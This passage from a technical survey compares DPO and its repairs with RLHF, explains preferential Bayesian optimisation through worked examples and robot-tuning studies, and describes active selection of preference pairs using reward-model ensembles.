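All three repairs count the apparent improvement as a deterioration, but each has a weakness. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's own push on the chosen response has a weight of at most 0.1, so a supervised term with α = 1 has at least ten times the weight and can pull the policy away from the reference model. Cho and colleagues calculate that an α of 0.1 is too small to solve the problem. DPOP's penalty can be outweighed. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 10 instead of 3, the loss drops to 0.513 even though the chosen response is still less likely than before. Under BDPO, the best policy for a single comparison always produces the chosen response, so BDPO keeps the overconfidence about unanimous labels that IPO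 was designed to prevent.

Choosing better pairs may help more than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term stopped the fall in refusals, but refusal rates rose more when Razin and colleagues trained with plain DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. DPO also worked well on human-labelled pairs of responses from a varied set of other models.

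### When the network cannot express the reward

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO training can go wrong when the network cannot produce the probabilities that DPO's derivation requires, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and produces the responses in the proportions e^θ, e^−θ and 1. θ starts at 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

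Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Their rewards differ by 1, so labellers prefer the first 73% of the time. The policy's implicit rewards for these two responses differ by beta times θ, and DPO matches the labels by making that product 1. But a positive θ also makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large beta, where the policy changes only a little. The table uses a beta of 1, which makes the same effect easier to see.

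| Policy | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, θ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards, θ ≈ −1 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| AuxDPO, θ = −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

In this example, DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training. If nearly all the comparisons had been between the first two responses, DPO would have set θ to −0.5 and improved the policy. The result depends on which pairs are most common in the data. Gopalan and colleagues contrast their example with an earlier one, from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), in which DPO did not change the policy.

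RLHF does better here because its reward model is separate from the policy and can represent rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Reinforcement learning then finds the best θ for those rewards. This assumes the reward model is accurate, which is doubtful in practice for a response that labellers rarely saw.

The repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the loss. The offsets can account for whatever the policy cannot express. Unrestricted offsets could explain every label and leave the policy untrained, so AuxDPO allows only those that would not change the policy RLHF arrives at. In the example, raising θ slightly takes as much probability from the second response as it gives to the first. Adding the same amount to the rewards of both would make no difference to the best θ, so their offsets must be equal. With θ at −0.5 and offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the totals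 are:

- −0.5 + 2.5 = 2 for the first response;
- 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 for the second;
- 0 + 1 = 1 for the third.

These match the true rewards, so the solution no longer depends on which pair labellers compared most. The policy is still worse than RLHF's because the offset rule is an approximation that becomes accurate only as beta grows. At a beta of 10, both methods give a θ of about −0.05.

For a language model, AuxDPO needs two offsets for every comparison and the gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities. With large models, it only approximates the rule, through a penalty on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. They trained it either on general comparisons from UltraFeedback or on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro.

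| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO did not do best in every test. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback, IPO was better at giving right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. The experiments also had no RLHF model for comparison, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap with RLHF that motivated it. Results on exam questions are also weak evidence of the quality of open-ended writing.

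### Responses that nobody compared

RLHF may use comparisons as old as DPO's, but its policy generates new responses throughout training, and the KL penalty applies to each one. DPO computes probabilities only for the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues analysed the consequences of this difference.

Suppose the reference model writes A or B and never C, and that DPO has learned implicit rewards for A and B that are both 0.05 too low. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is correct, so training does not fix either error. With a beta of 0.1, an error of 0.05 multiplies each probability by e^−0.5, or 0.61. The missing 39% goes to C, which appears in no comparison. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises it.

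To rule this out, DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage. For every response and every policy that training could produce, the policy's probability divided by the reference model's must stay below some constant C. Under global coverage, if the implicit rewards have an average squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the policy's penalised reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant multiple of C√ε.

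RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the policy's average score by at most 2R. The KL penalty for the optimal policy cannot exceed this gain, so its divergence is at most 2R/β. Developers can keep the scores within this range by clipping them.

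These guarantees explain the difference between the methods better than they predict results. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence is never infinite. But there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and some must have a probability below 10^−470, so C could be too large for DPO's guarantee to be useful. RLHF's limit is also loose, since it allows a divergence of 120 when scores lie between −3 and 3 and beta is 0.05. Raheja and Pochhi summarise the result as a proof that online methods need coverage of the best policy only. But Song and colleagues proved it under a stronger condition, and they conjecture that covering only the best policy is not enough for ordinary RLHF.

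Good coverage does not prevent DPO from failing if the network cannot express the reward. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reference model produced each of the three responses a third of the time, and DPO still failed. Song and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to this example because it assumes that the implicit rewards fit the true ones on the reference model's responses.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), runs DPO on the fixed comparisons while the policy also generates new responses, which are used only to measure and penalise the KL divergence. These responses don't need labels, and there is no reward model or critic. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO cut the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. PPO's published win rate on the same task was higher.

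Xu and colleagues found that training on old comparisons can hurt DPO in practice. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned to follow instructions from a different dataset and ran DPO on SafeRLHF, whose responses the model had not written. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning first on SafeRLHF's safe responses raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. When they instead had the model write new responses for a reward model to label, two rounds of DPO reached 99.7%, but the responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

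### DPO against RLHF

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the most controlled comparison. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method on five datasets of up to 60,908 comparisons. Both methods used the same labels, but PPO also generated its own responses. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher on average with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

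PPO led by 0.7 points on average, but the differences were larger for some skills. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, perhaps because its models more often worked through problems step by step. DPO was ahead by 2.5 points on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. On the other four datasets, DPO's average safety score was slightly higher.

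The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Training with DPO on 14 different datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training. A developer choosing between collecting better comparisons and switching to PPO would probably gain more from the better comparisons.

Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO's advantage narrowed to 36% against 28%. The gap was widest on programming contests. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the CodeContest problems before this training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO on fixed pairs, which left it writing meaningless fragments of code. But the labels here came from running the programs on test cases. PPO received the results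 directly as rewards, whereas DPO had to learn from pairs of correct and incorrect programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from human preferences.

The same study shows that PPO can easily make a model worse. On introductory problems from another set, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% with five attempts before reinforcement learning and 18.0% after a basic version of PPO. Rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised this to 44.4%. Even the tuned version did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, which went from 30.0% to 29.4%. Rafailov and colleagues' early results, in which DPO beat PPO on summaries, may partly reflect how hard PPO is to tune. Ivison and colleagues, whose tests favoured PPO, agree that DPO saves computing power, time and engineering work.

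Researchers disagree about why RLHF tends to outperform DPO. Song and colleagues emphasise coverage, but *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that neither coverage nor data quality could convincingly explain the gap on its own. In its experiments, policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people would prefer, while policies trained online were better at writing good responses. This suggests that a policy learns something from training on its own responses that it cannot learn from comparing responses from other sources.

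These head-to-head tests all date from 2024 and used models with at most 34 billion parameters. The newer studies by Cho, by Gopalan and by Liu and colleagues compare DPO only with its variants, so they cannot show whether the repaired versions match RLHF.

### What developers have used

In 2023 and 2024, teams with more resources tended to use RLHF, and teams with fewer tended to use DPO. Xu and colleagues describe ChatGPT and Claude as trained using RLHF with a reward model, while DPO dominated academic benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 among the strong open models trained with DPO. Razin and colleagues add Meta's Llama 3, so large teams used DPO too.

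For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without comparisons. Software checks the final answer or runs the code, and the result becomes the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Xu and colleagues gave a generated program 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. This method avoids the errors of a learned reward model, although a program that passes incomplete tests may still be wrong.

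Much recent work on reinforcement learning for language models concerns this setting. Liu and colleagues list GRPO and three successors that change how it clips updates, measures probability ratios or samples responses. They note that all four need a verifiable reward and fresh responses from the policy, and place DPO and KTO in a separate category, for fixed sets of human preferences. An assistant can be trained with both approaches, since it may have to solve equations, which a program can check, and write condolence letters, which only people can judge.

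### Choosing a method

The evidence supports starting with different methods for different data and budgets. With any method, comparing the model's responses before and after training is worthwhile, because training made the model worse in several of these experiments.

| Situation | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons of the model's own responses, and a small budget | DPO | PPO's average lead was only 0.7 points in the tests by Ivison and colleagues |
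| Many pairs with nearly identical responses, such as two refusals | DPO on the most distinct pairs, or with a supervised term | Both prevented the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed |
| Comparisons of other models' responses | Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then iterative DPO | Each step made responses safer in the experiments by Xu and colleagues |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses | KTO | It does not need pairs |
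| One label per pair, and a policy that becomes overconfident | IPO, or DPO stopped early | IPO sets a finite target for the gap |
| Enough computing power to generate responses, but no one to label them | HyPO | It penalises drift without new labels |
| A good reward model, and time to tune the training | PPO or RLOO | PPO did better on coding and reasoning, and RLOO needs no critic |
| Answers that a program can check | Reinforcement learning on the result of the check | It needs neither comparisons nor a reward model |

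## Preferential Bayesian optimisation and how RLHF and DPO relate to it

RLHF and DPO usually train on tens of thousands of comparisons. An engineer tuning a robot may have time for only fifteen, because the robot has to carry out each option before anyone can judge it. Preferential Bayesian optimisation (PBO) can work with so few because it estimates the uncertainty in its predictions and uses that estimate to choose each comparison.

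### The method step by step

PBO assumes that a person has a hidden utility function f, where f(x) measures how much the person likes setting x. This utility corresponds to the reward in RLHF.

Before the first question, the program needs a prior, a starting assumption about what f might look like. Most PBO methods use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the utilities at any finite set of settings as jointly normal, usually with a mean of zero. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between two settings' utilities according to how close the settings are. This correlation lets one answer change the estimates for similar settings.

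The second ingredient is a likelihood, which links utilities to answers. Chu and Ghahramani used the probit form:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula follows if the person's impression of each option is its utility plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the person picks the option that seems better. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, the result is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. After rescaling, the two curves are nearly identical.

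Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answers so far to give the posterior, an updated distribution over utility functions. The exact posterior is not a normal distribution and is hard to compute with, so programs approximate it. Laplace's method, a common choice, finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal distribution around them. The true posterior can be very lopsided, and De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Capture Human Preference* that Laplace's method then approximates it poorly.

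An acquisition rule uses the posterior to choose the next pair to compare. To explore, it should look for pairs where the probability that one setting beats the other is uncertain. González and colleagues point out that the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict may not be the most informative. If a person likes two settings equally and each wins 50 of 100 comparisons, the next result is as unpredictable as the first, but there is little left to learn because the results are already good evidence that the probability is near 0.5.

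The person compares the chosen pair, the program updates the posterior, and the cycle repeats. After the last comparison, the program recommends the setting with the highest average utility under the posterior.

### Three settings and two answers

Suppose a suspension dial has three settings: soft, medium and firm. The prior gives each setting's utility a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring settings and 0.13 between soft and firm. Utility is in units where √2 σ equals 1.

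Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, give a formula for how one answer changes the average utility of any setting x:

new mean = old mean + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov( f(x), f(winner) − f(loser) ) / s

Here φ is the normal density, s is the square root of 1 plus the variance of f(winner) − f(loser), and τ is the expected value of that difference, divided by s.

The passenger first compares soft with firm and prefers soft. Both start with a mean of 0, so τ is 0 and the first factor is 0.80. The covariance for soft is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87, and s is √(1.74 + 1) = 1.66. Soft's mean therefore rises by 0.80 × 0.87 / 1.66 = 0.42, and firm's falls by the same amount. Medium is equally similar to both, so its mean stays at 0.

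The passenger then compares soft with medium and prefers medium. (For this step, the example replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution that has the same means and covariances.)

| Mean utility | Soft | Medium | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After soft beats firm | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| After medium beats soft | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.18 |

The program would now recommend medium, by a small margin. Firm's mean rose although the passenger did not try it again, because firm resembles medium more than it resembles soft. The program had given the second answer a probability of only 37%, and the first factor in the formula is larger for surprising answers. That factor was 1.02 here and would have been 0.60 if soft had won. The loss for a reward model has the same property. The approximation causes little error in this example, where the exact means are 0.24,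 0.32 and −0.19.

### Three rules for choosing the pair

Duelling Thompson sampling, which González and colleagues introduced, draws one possible preference function at random from the posterior, so more plausible functions are drawn more often. The first option in the pair is the setting that, under this function, would win most often on average against all the others. The second is the setting whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. After the passenger's first answer, about 30% of draws would rank medium above soft and 20% would rank firm above soft, so the rule would sometimes try settings that currently look worse. A simpler version draws two functions and compares the best setting from each.

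The second rule comes from Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option, where q is the number of options in each question. The rule chooses the options that maximise

E[ max( f(x₁), …, f(x_q) ) ]

If a person never makes mistakes, the program can recommend whichever option wins, and this formula gives the winner's expected utility. Before the first answer, soft against firm scores 0.53 and either pair of neighbours scores 0.36, so the rule starts with the two extremes. Before the second answer, the scores are:

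| Pair | qEUBO score | Expected gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Soft and medium | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Soft and firm | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Medium and firm | 0.15 | 0 |

The last column shows how much the answer is expected to raise the mean utility of the recommended setting, allowing for noise in the answer. Researchers call this the knowledge gradient, and Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for it. Comparing medium with firm gains nothing, because the program would recommend soft whichever won.

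Astudillo and colleagues proved that, when answers contain no noise, a question that maximises qEUBO also maximises the knowledge gradient, so it is the best question to ask if it is the last one. With logistic noise of level λ, which divides the difference in utility inside the logistic function, the pair that maximises qEUBO may not be the best one to ask. The resulting loss in expected utility is at most 0.28λ, even compared with asking the best question of someone who never makes mistakes.

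Rules based on optimistic bounds score an uncertain setting by how good it could plausibly be. One version compares the current favourite with the highest-scoring challenger, where a challenger's score is its expected lead over the favourite plus a multiple of that lead's standard deviation. The multiple controls how much the program explores. In the example, after the first answer, medium is expected to trail soft by 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.79, and firm by 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1.02. With a multiple of 1, medium scores 0.37 and firm 0.18, so the passenger would compare soft with medium. With a multiple of 2, firm is narrowly ahead of medium, at 1.20 to 1.16.

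Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, apply optimism to whole utility functions. Their method keeps every function that fits the person's answers almost as well as the best-fitting one, then looks for the setting whose utility could exceed the previous setting's by the most under any of these functions. Comparing each new setting with the last one halves the number of trials, as long as the person can remember the previous trial.

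Expected improvement, a rule from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, works badly when the data are comparisons. It selects settings likely to beat the best one so far and avoids measuring that best one again. But comparing a new setting with the current best is one of the main ways to judge it, as Astudillo and colleagues point out. Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tested eight rules and random choice on standard problems. A duelling rule based on upper confidence bounds came joint first with 141 points, two Thompson sampling rules scored 106 and 101, and expected improvement scored 23, barely above the 21 for random pairs. In Astudillo and colleagues' later tests, with up to 150 questions, qEUBO beat the other rules on all but one problem. Offering four options at a time led to faster progress per question than offering two.

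### Tuning robots with people

In most of these tests, a formula stood in for the person. De Witte and colleagues, at Ghent University, had an expert compare pushes by a real robot arm. The arm had to push a square block to a target with a single finger, and four numbers controlled how quickly it corrected errors in the block's position and angle and in the point of contact. In each run, the expert compared 30 pushes in 15 pairs. The first two pairs were random, and an acquisition rule chose the other 13.

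The push took about 6 seconds with the best settings and about 20 seconds with a poor set of starting values. The two-option version of qEUBO did best of the three rules the researchers tried on the robot. An optimistic rule came second, but it often proposed settings close to the current best and so explored little. Some runs also got stuck proposing the highest or lowest allowed value of one parameter.

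The researchers also tested whether the expert could have written the objective down. The expert designed a cost formula that combined the duration of the push, the final distance from the target and the amount of sideways movement. After the experiments, the researchers adjusted the weights so that the pushes the expert liked best had the lowest costs. The expert's choices still often disagreed with the formula. One slow push that needed a large correction at the end had a fairly low cost, because no term penalised that behaviour. The disagreement also weakens the ranking of the three rules, since the researchers measured progress with the same formula.

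They then trained a Gaussian process on all the expert's comparisons and used its predictions as the cost in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, without asking the expert any more questions. The resulting settings scored better on this learned cost than those from the original runs, as expected, since the optimiser minimised it directly. Trials on the robot provide stronger evidence, as the expert's judgement of the new pushes agreed with the predictions.

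A second study shows how results can differ between people. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) had three members of their laboratory tune a small quadcopter's backflip. Each person adjusted two timing parameters over 15 trials from the same starting point. One ended with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one.

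Users could also report a crash, and the program then recorded that the crashed setting had lost to every successful one. This discourages trials of similar settings, which saves time because the median trial took 75 seconds if the quadcopter crashed and 25 seconds otherwise. On a pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with crash reporting and 8 of 20 without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

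The same researchers used simulations to test what each new setting should be compared with. After equal numbers of trials, comparing it with the best setting so far gave slightly better results than comparing it with the previous setting or comparing two new settings with each other, which takes two trials per answer. Comparing with the previous setting, as Xu, Wang and colleagues do, also led to more crashes.

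### Comparisons against numerical scores

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that, as the required accuracy increases, the number of questions need not grow any faster for a search that uses only comparisons than for one that uses scores.

Their result concerns regret, which measures how much worse the options in each question are than the best possible one. For each option, they take the best setting's chance of beating it and subtract 50%, then average the two results. If the best setting would beat one option 73% of the time and the other 60% of the time, that question adds (0.23 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.165 to the total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total after T questions grows no faster than

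√( Γ(T) × T )

where Γ(T), the maximum information gain, measures how much T answers could reveal about the utility function. It depends on the kernel and on the number of parameters. For very smooth functions it grows extremely slowly, so four times as many questions roughly halve the average regret per question. The best methods that receive numerical scores have the same rate.

Earlier bounds for comparisons were much worse, partly because lopsided contests reveal little. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the best setting beats the worst 99.995% of the time, so the answer gives almost no information about the exact size of the gap. One earlier bound included the square of a constant that exceeds 22,000 in this case. The new algorithm avoids this by working in rounds. In each round, it chooses the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, then eliminates every setting that is unlikely to be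 the best, so later questions involve closer contests. With a budget of 100 questions, the first round has 10 and the second has 32.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a utility function that never changes.
- The function is as smooth as a known kernel implies, and there is a limit on how sharply it can vary.
- The number of questions exceeds some minimum, so the guarantee may not cover a run of 15.

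The bound also ignores constants, so a search with comparisons could need several times as many questions as one with scores and still satisfy it. The match with scores is informal too, as Kayal and colleagues acknowledge, because the known lower limit for scores assumes normal noise, whereas the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, people made more mistakes when scoring than when comparing, which suggests that the constants may sometimes be smaller for comparisons.

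Some problems allow both measurements and comparisons. For example, a chemist can measure a compound's strength in the laboratory or say which of two compounds is likely to be stronger. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) treat the expert's comparisons as noisy evidence about the measurable quantity. Their method chooses between asking the expert and taking a measurement according to the cost and value of each. Cheap comparisons greatly reduced the number of measurements needed. When comparisons were expensive or unreliable, the method relied on measurements and did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

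### Why more parameters cost so much

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Kayal and colleagues' results for the Matérn kernel, a common choice for moderately smooth functions, show how quickly. To bring the error below ε, their algorithm needs a number of questions proportional to

(1/ε)^(2 + d/ν)

where d is the number of parameters and ν is the smoothness of the function. With ν = 2.5, halving the error takes about 7 times as many questions with two parameters, 12 times as many with four, 64 times as many with ten and 4 million times as many with fifty. These are worst-case rates, but they explain why most applications of PBO tune only a few parameters.

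Choosing each question also takes longer as answers accumulate. The Gaussian process uses a matrix with a row and a column for every setting tried, and the time for the main calculation grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so doubling the number of settings makes it take about eight times as long. In a test with ten parameters, the PBO program that Cercola and colleagues used ran out of memory after 650 of 4,000 planned questions. The limit depends heavily on the software and hardware. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) ran qEUBO with 64 parameters for 640 steps in about 80 minutes.

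Their own methods reduce the number of questions by searching near a promising setting instead of everywhere. The most reliable one, TuRPBO, keeps a region around the best setting so far and proposes challengers only from inside it. The region grows after several challengers in a row win and shrinks after several lose. Another method, PrefSQP, uses comparisons with nearby settings to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility function, then moves in the direction that should improve it most.

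The researchers tested these methods on two simulated walking robots, one with 33 parameters and the other with 102. Each search started from the best of several random attempts and ran for ten steps per parameter. TuRPBO found the best final settings for both robots. The local methods also tried fewer bad settings, which matters when a bad trial can damage a machine. Searching the whole parameter space remained competitive on smooth problems with few parameters, and it did better than some local methods when they started from a poor setting.

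A computer made all the comparisons in this study, and few people would have the patience to make that many. If the robot with 102 parameters needed one 30-second comparison per step, a full run would take a person eight and a half hours.

### The three methods side by side

| | PBO | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is searched | Settings of a machine or design, usually a few numbers | Policies, by adjusting a language model's parameters | Policies, by adjusting a language model's parameters |
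| Surrogate | Gaussian process | Reward model | The policy, through its implicit reward |
| Treatment of uncertainty | A full distribution over each setting's utility | Usually none, with a single score for each response | Usually none, with a single implicit reward for each response |
| Who picks the questions | An acquisition rule, one question at a time | The developer, usually by sampling responses in batches | Whoever built the dataset |
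| Typical number of comparisons | 15 per run in Ghent, and up to 150 in Astudillo and colleagues' tests | 700 to 5,500 for robots and games, and about 65,000 for Reddit summaries | Up to 60,908 in Ivison and colleagues' tests, and 170,000 conversations in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment |
| What restrains the search | Limits on each parameter and the number of questions | The KL penalty | The reference model and beta, through the loss |
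| What is returned | One recommended setting | A policy that can answer new prompts | A policy that can answer new prompts |

### Where the likeness holds

PBO, RLHF and DPO all infer hidden scores from choices, using the same or nearly the same likelihood. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out that their PBO method assumes the same Bradley-Terry model that is used to train large language models.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation (PBO) and RLHF can both be described as contextual duelling bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In a duelling bandit, it chooses two options and observes only which one wins. In the contextual version, the learner also receives information at the start of each round, and the best option may depend on it. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) name the fine-tuning of language models as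 one application. The prompt is the context, the possible responses are the options, and the reward model estimates the hidden reward. PBO is the case where the context never changes and the options usually form a continuous range.

This view helps explain why the total numbers of comparisons differ so much. InstructGPT's rankings gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, and each run in Ghent used 15 for its one task. Much of the difference comes from the number of contexts, since OpenAI had tens of thousands of prompts. A reward model can also apply what it learned from one prompt to others, whereas the robot's Gaussian process covers a single pushing task.

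Verma and colleagues train a neural network on comparisons, using essentially the same loss as a reward model, and prove a limit on its error in estimating the difference in reward between any two options. They apply this result to the reward models in RLHF. But the proof requires an extremely wide network and a finite set of options in each round, so it gives little information about the accuracy of any particular reward model in use.

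### Where it breaks down

PBO looks for one best option, while RLHF produces a probability distribution over responses. In the earlier three-response example, PBO would recommend B, but the best RLHF policy at a beta of 1 writes B only 59% of the time. The two methods give the same result only as beta approaches zero.

PBO and RLHF also treat unfamiliar options in opposite ways. An optimistic rule in PBO favours settings with uncertain utilities, because trying one takes a single question and the answer corrects the model. RLHF usually trains for many updates without new comparisons to correct the reward model, so it relies on the KL penalty to discourage unfamiliar responses. The penalty is only a rough substitute for measuring uncertainty, because a response can be rare under the reference model even if labellers have compared many like it, and the reward model can still score a common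 response unreliably.

DPO differs from PBO even more than RLHF does. In PBO, the Gaussian process estimates utilities and a separate calculation finds the best setting, much as RLHF separates the reward model from the policy. In DPO, the same model serves as both policy and reward model, so any limit on the policies it can represent also distorts the rewards, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. If the Gaussian process in PBO estimates an option's utility wrongly, the available options stay the same, and further questions can correct the estimate.

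Ordinary DPO collects no new preferences during training. Iterative DPO does, but it usually selects comparisons without considering how much the policy would learn from each answer. Developers can add an acquisition rule to language model training to make this selection, as Cercola and colleagues did with RLHF.

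## Choosing which comparisons to ask for when training language models

A language model can quickly write 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. Few developers could pay people to judge every pair, and many of the judgements would be worthless because the two responses mean the same thing. The usual practice is to have labellers compare two responses chosen at random. Active selection instead uses a model's predictions to choose the pair, as acquisition rules do in preferential Bayesian optimisation. In experiments on language models, some selection rules have cut the number of labels needed severalfold, while others have done no better than random selection, or worse.

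### Toss-ups and gaps in the data

As in preferential Bayesian optimisation, the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict may not be the most informative. A reward model can predict a 50% win rate because it has learned that labellers are evenly split, or because its training data contain nothing like the pair. Another labeller's answer is likely to add much only in the second case. Researchers call uncertainty from split opinions "aleatoric" and uncertainty from missing data "epistemic".

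Distinguishing the two requires more than one prediction, such as those from an ensemble of reward models. Suppose four reward models, trained from different random starting points, each predict the chance that response A beats response B.

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known toss-up | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Too little data | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

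The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Asking about the pair with the highest variance avoids the known toss-up, even though both pairs have the same mean.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the simpler intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. The Bradley-Terry model partly supports this. The information an answer gives about the last layer of a reward model is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, where p is the predicted win rate. If the differences are equal, a pair at 50% gives about five times as much information as a pair at 95%. But comparing two copies of the same response, which is also a perfect tie, gives no information because the difference between them is zero. The formula also takes no account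 of earlier answers, so the hundredth question about an evenly split pair counts as much as the first.

### Ensembles that choose the questions

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to compare, with mixed results. Each model was trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance across the models' predictions. They called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. A variance calculated from only three predictions is also very noisy.

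Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the idea with a much larger ensemble in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Their reward model has 100 small networks attached to its main network, and these add less than 5% to its parameters. Each member of the ensemble combines a trainable network with a fixed one, whose random weights make the members start with different scores. Training corrects these differences where there are comparisons to learn from, so the members' scores become similar for familiar responses but still differ for unfamiliar ones.

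Training proceeds in small batches:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the program calculates how much the 100 members disagree about each of the 120 pairs, and sends the pair with the greatest variance for labelling.
3. The program updates the reward model and the ensemble on the 64 answers.
4. The program updates the policy on the labelled pairs, and also on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then updates the policy again on 64 more prompts without asking for labels.

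For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE. Each response in a pair gets a signal equal to its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so if the reward model gives A a 73% chance, A's signal is +0.23 and B's is −0.23. With these signals alone, online training improved the policy for a while, but then the policy collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each signal, called an affirmative nudge. A nudge of 0.01, for example, would change the signals to +0.24 and −0.22. They do not explain why it works. Perhaps equal and opposite signals can make both responses less likely, as sometimes happens in DPO, and the nudge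 counteracts this by favouring increases in probability. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

With this method, the policy matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons after fewer than 20,000.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

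| Method | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | A policy retrained after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online RLHF | The current policy, updated after every 64 comparisons | Random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, updated after every 64 comparisons | Greatest ensemble variance |

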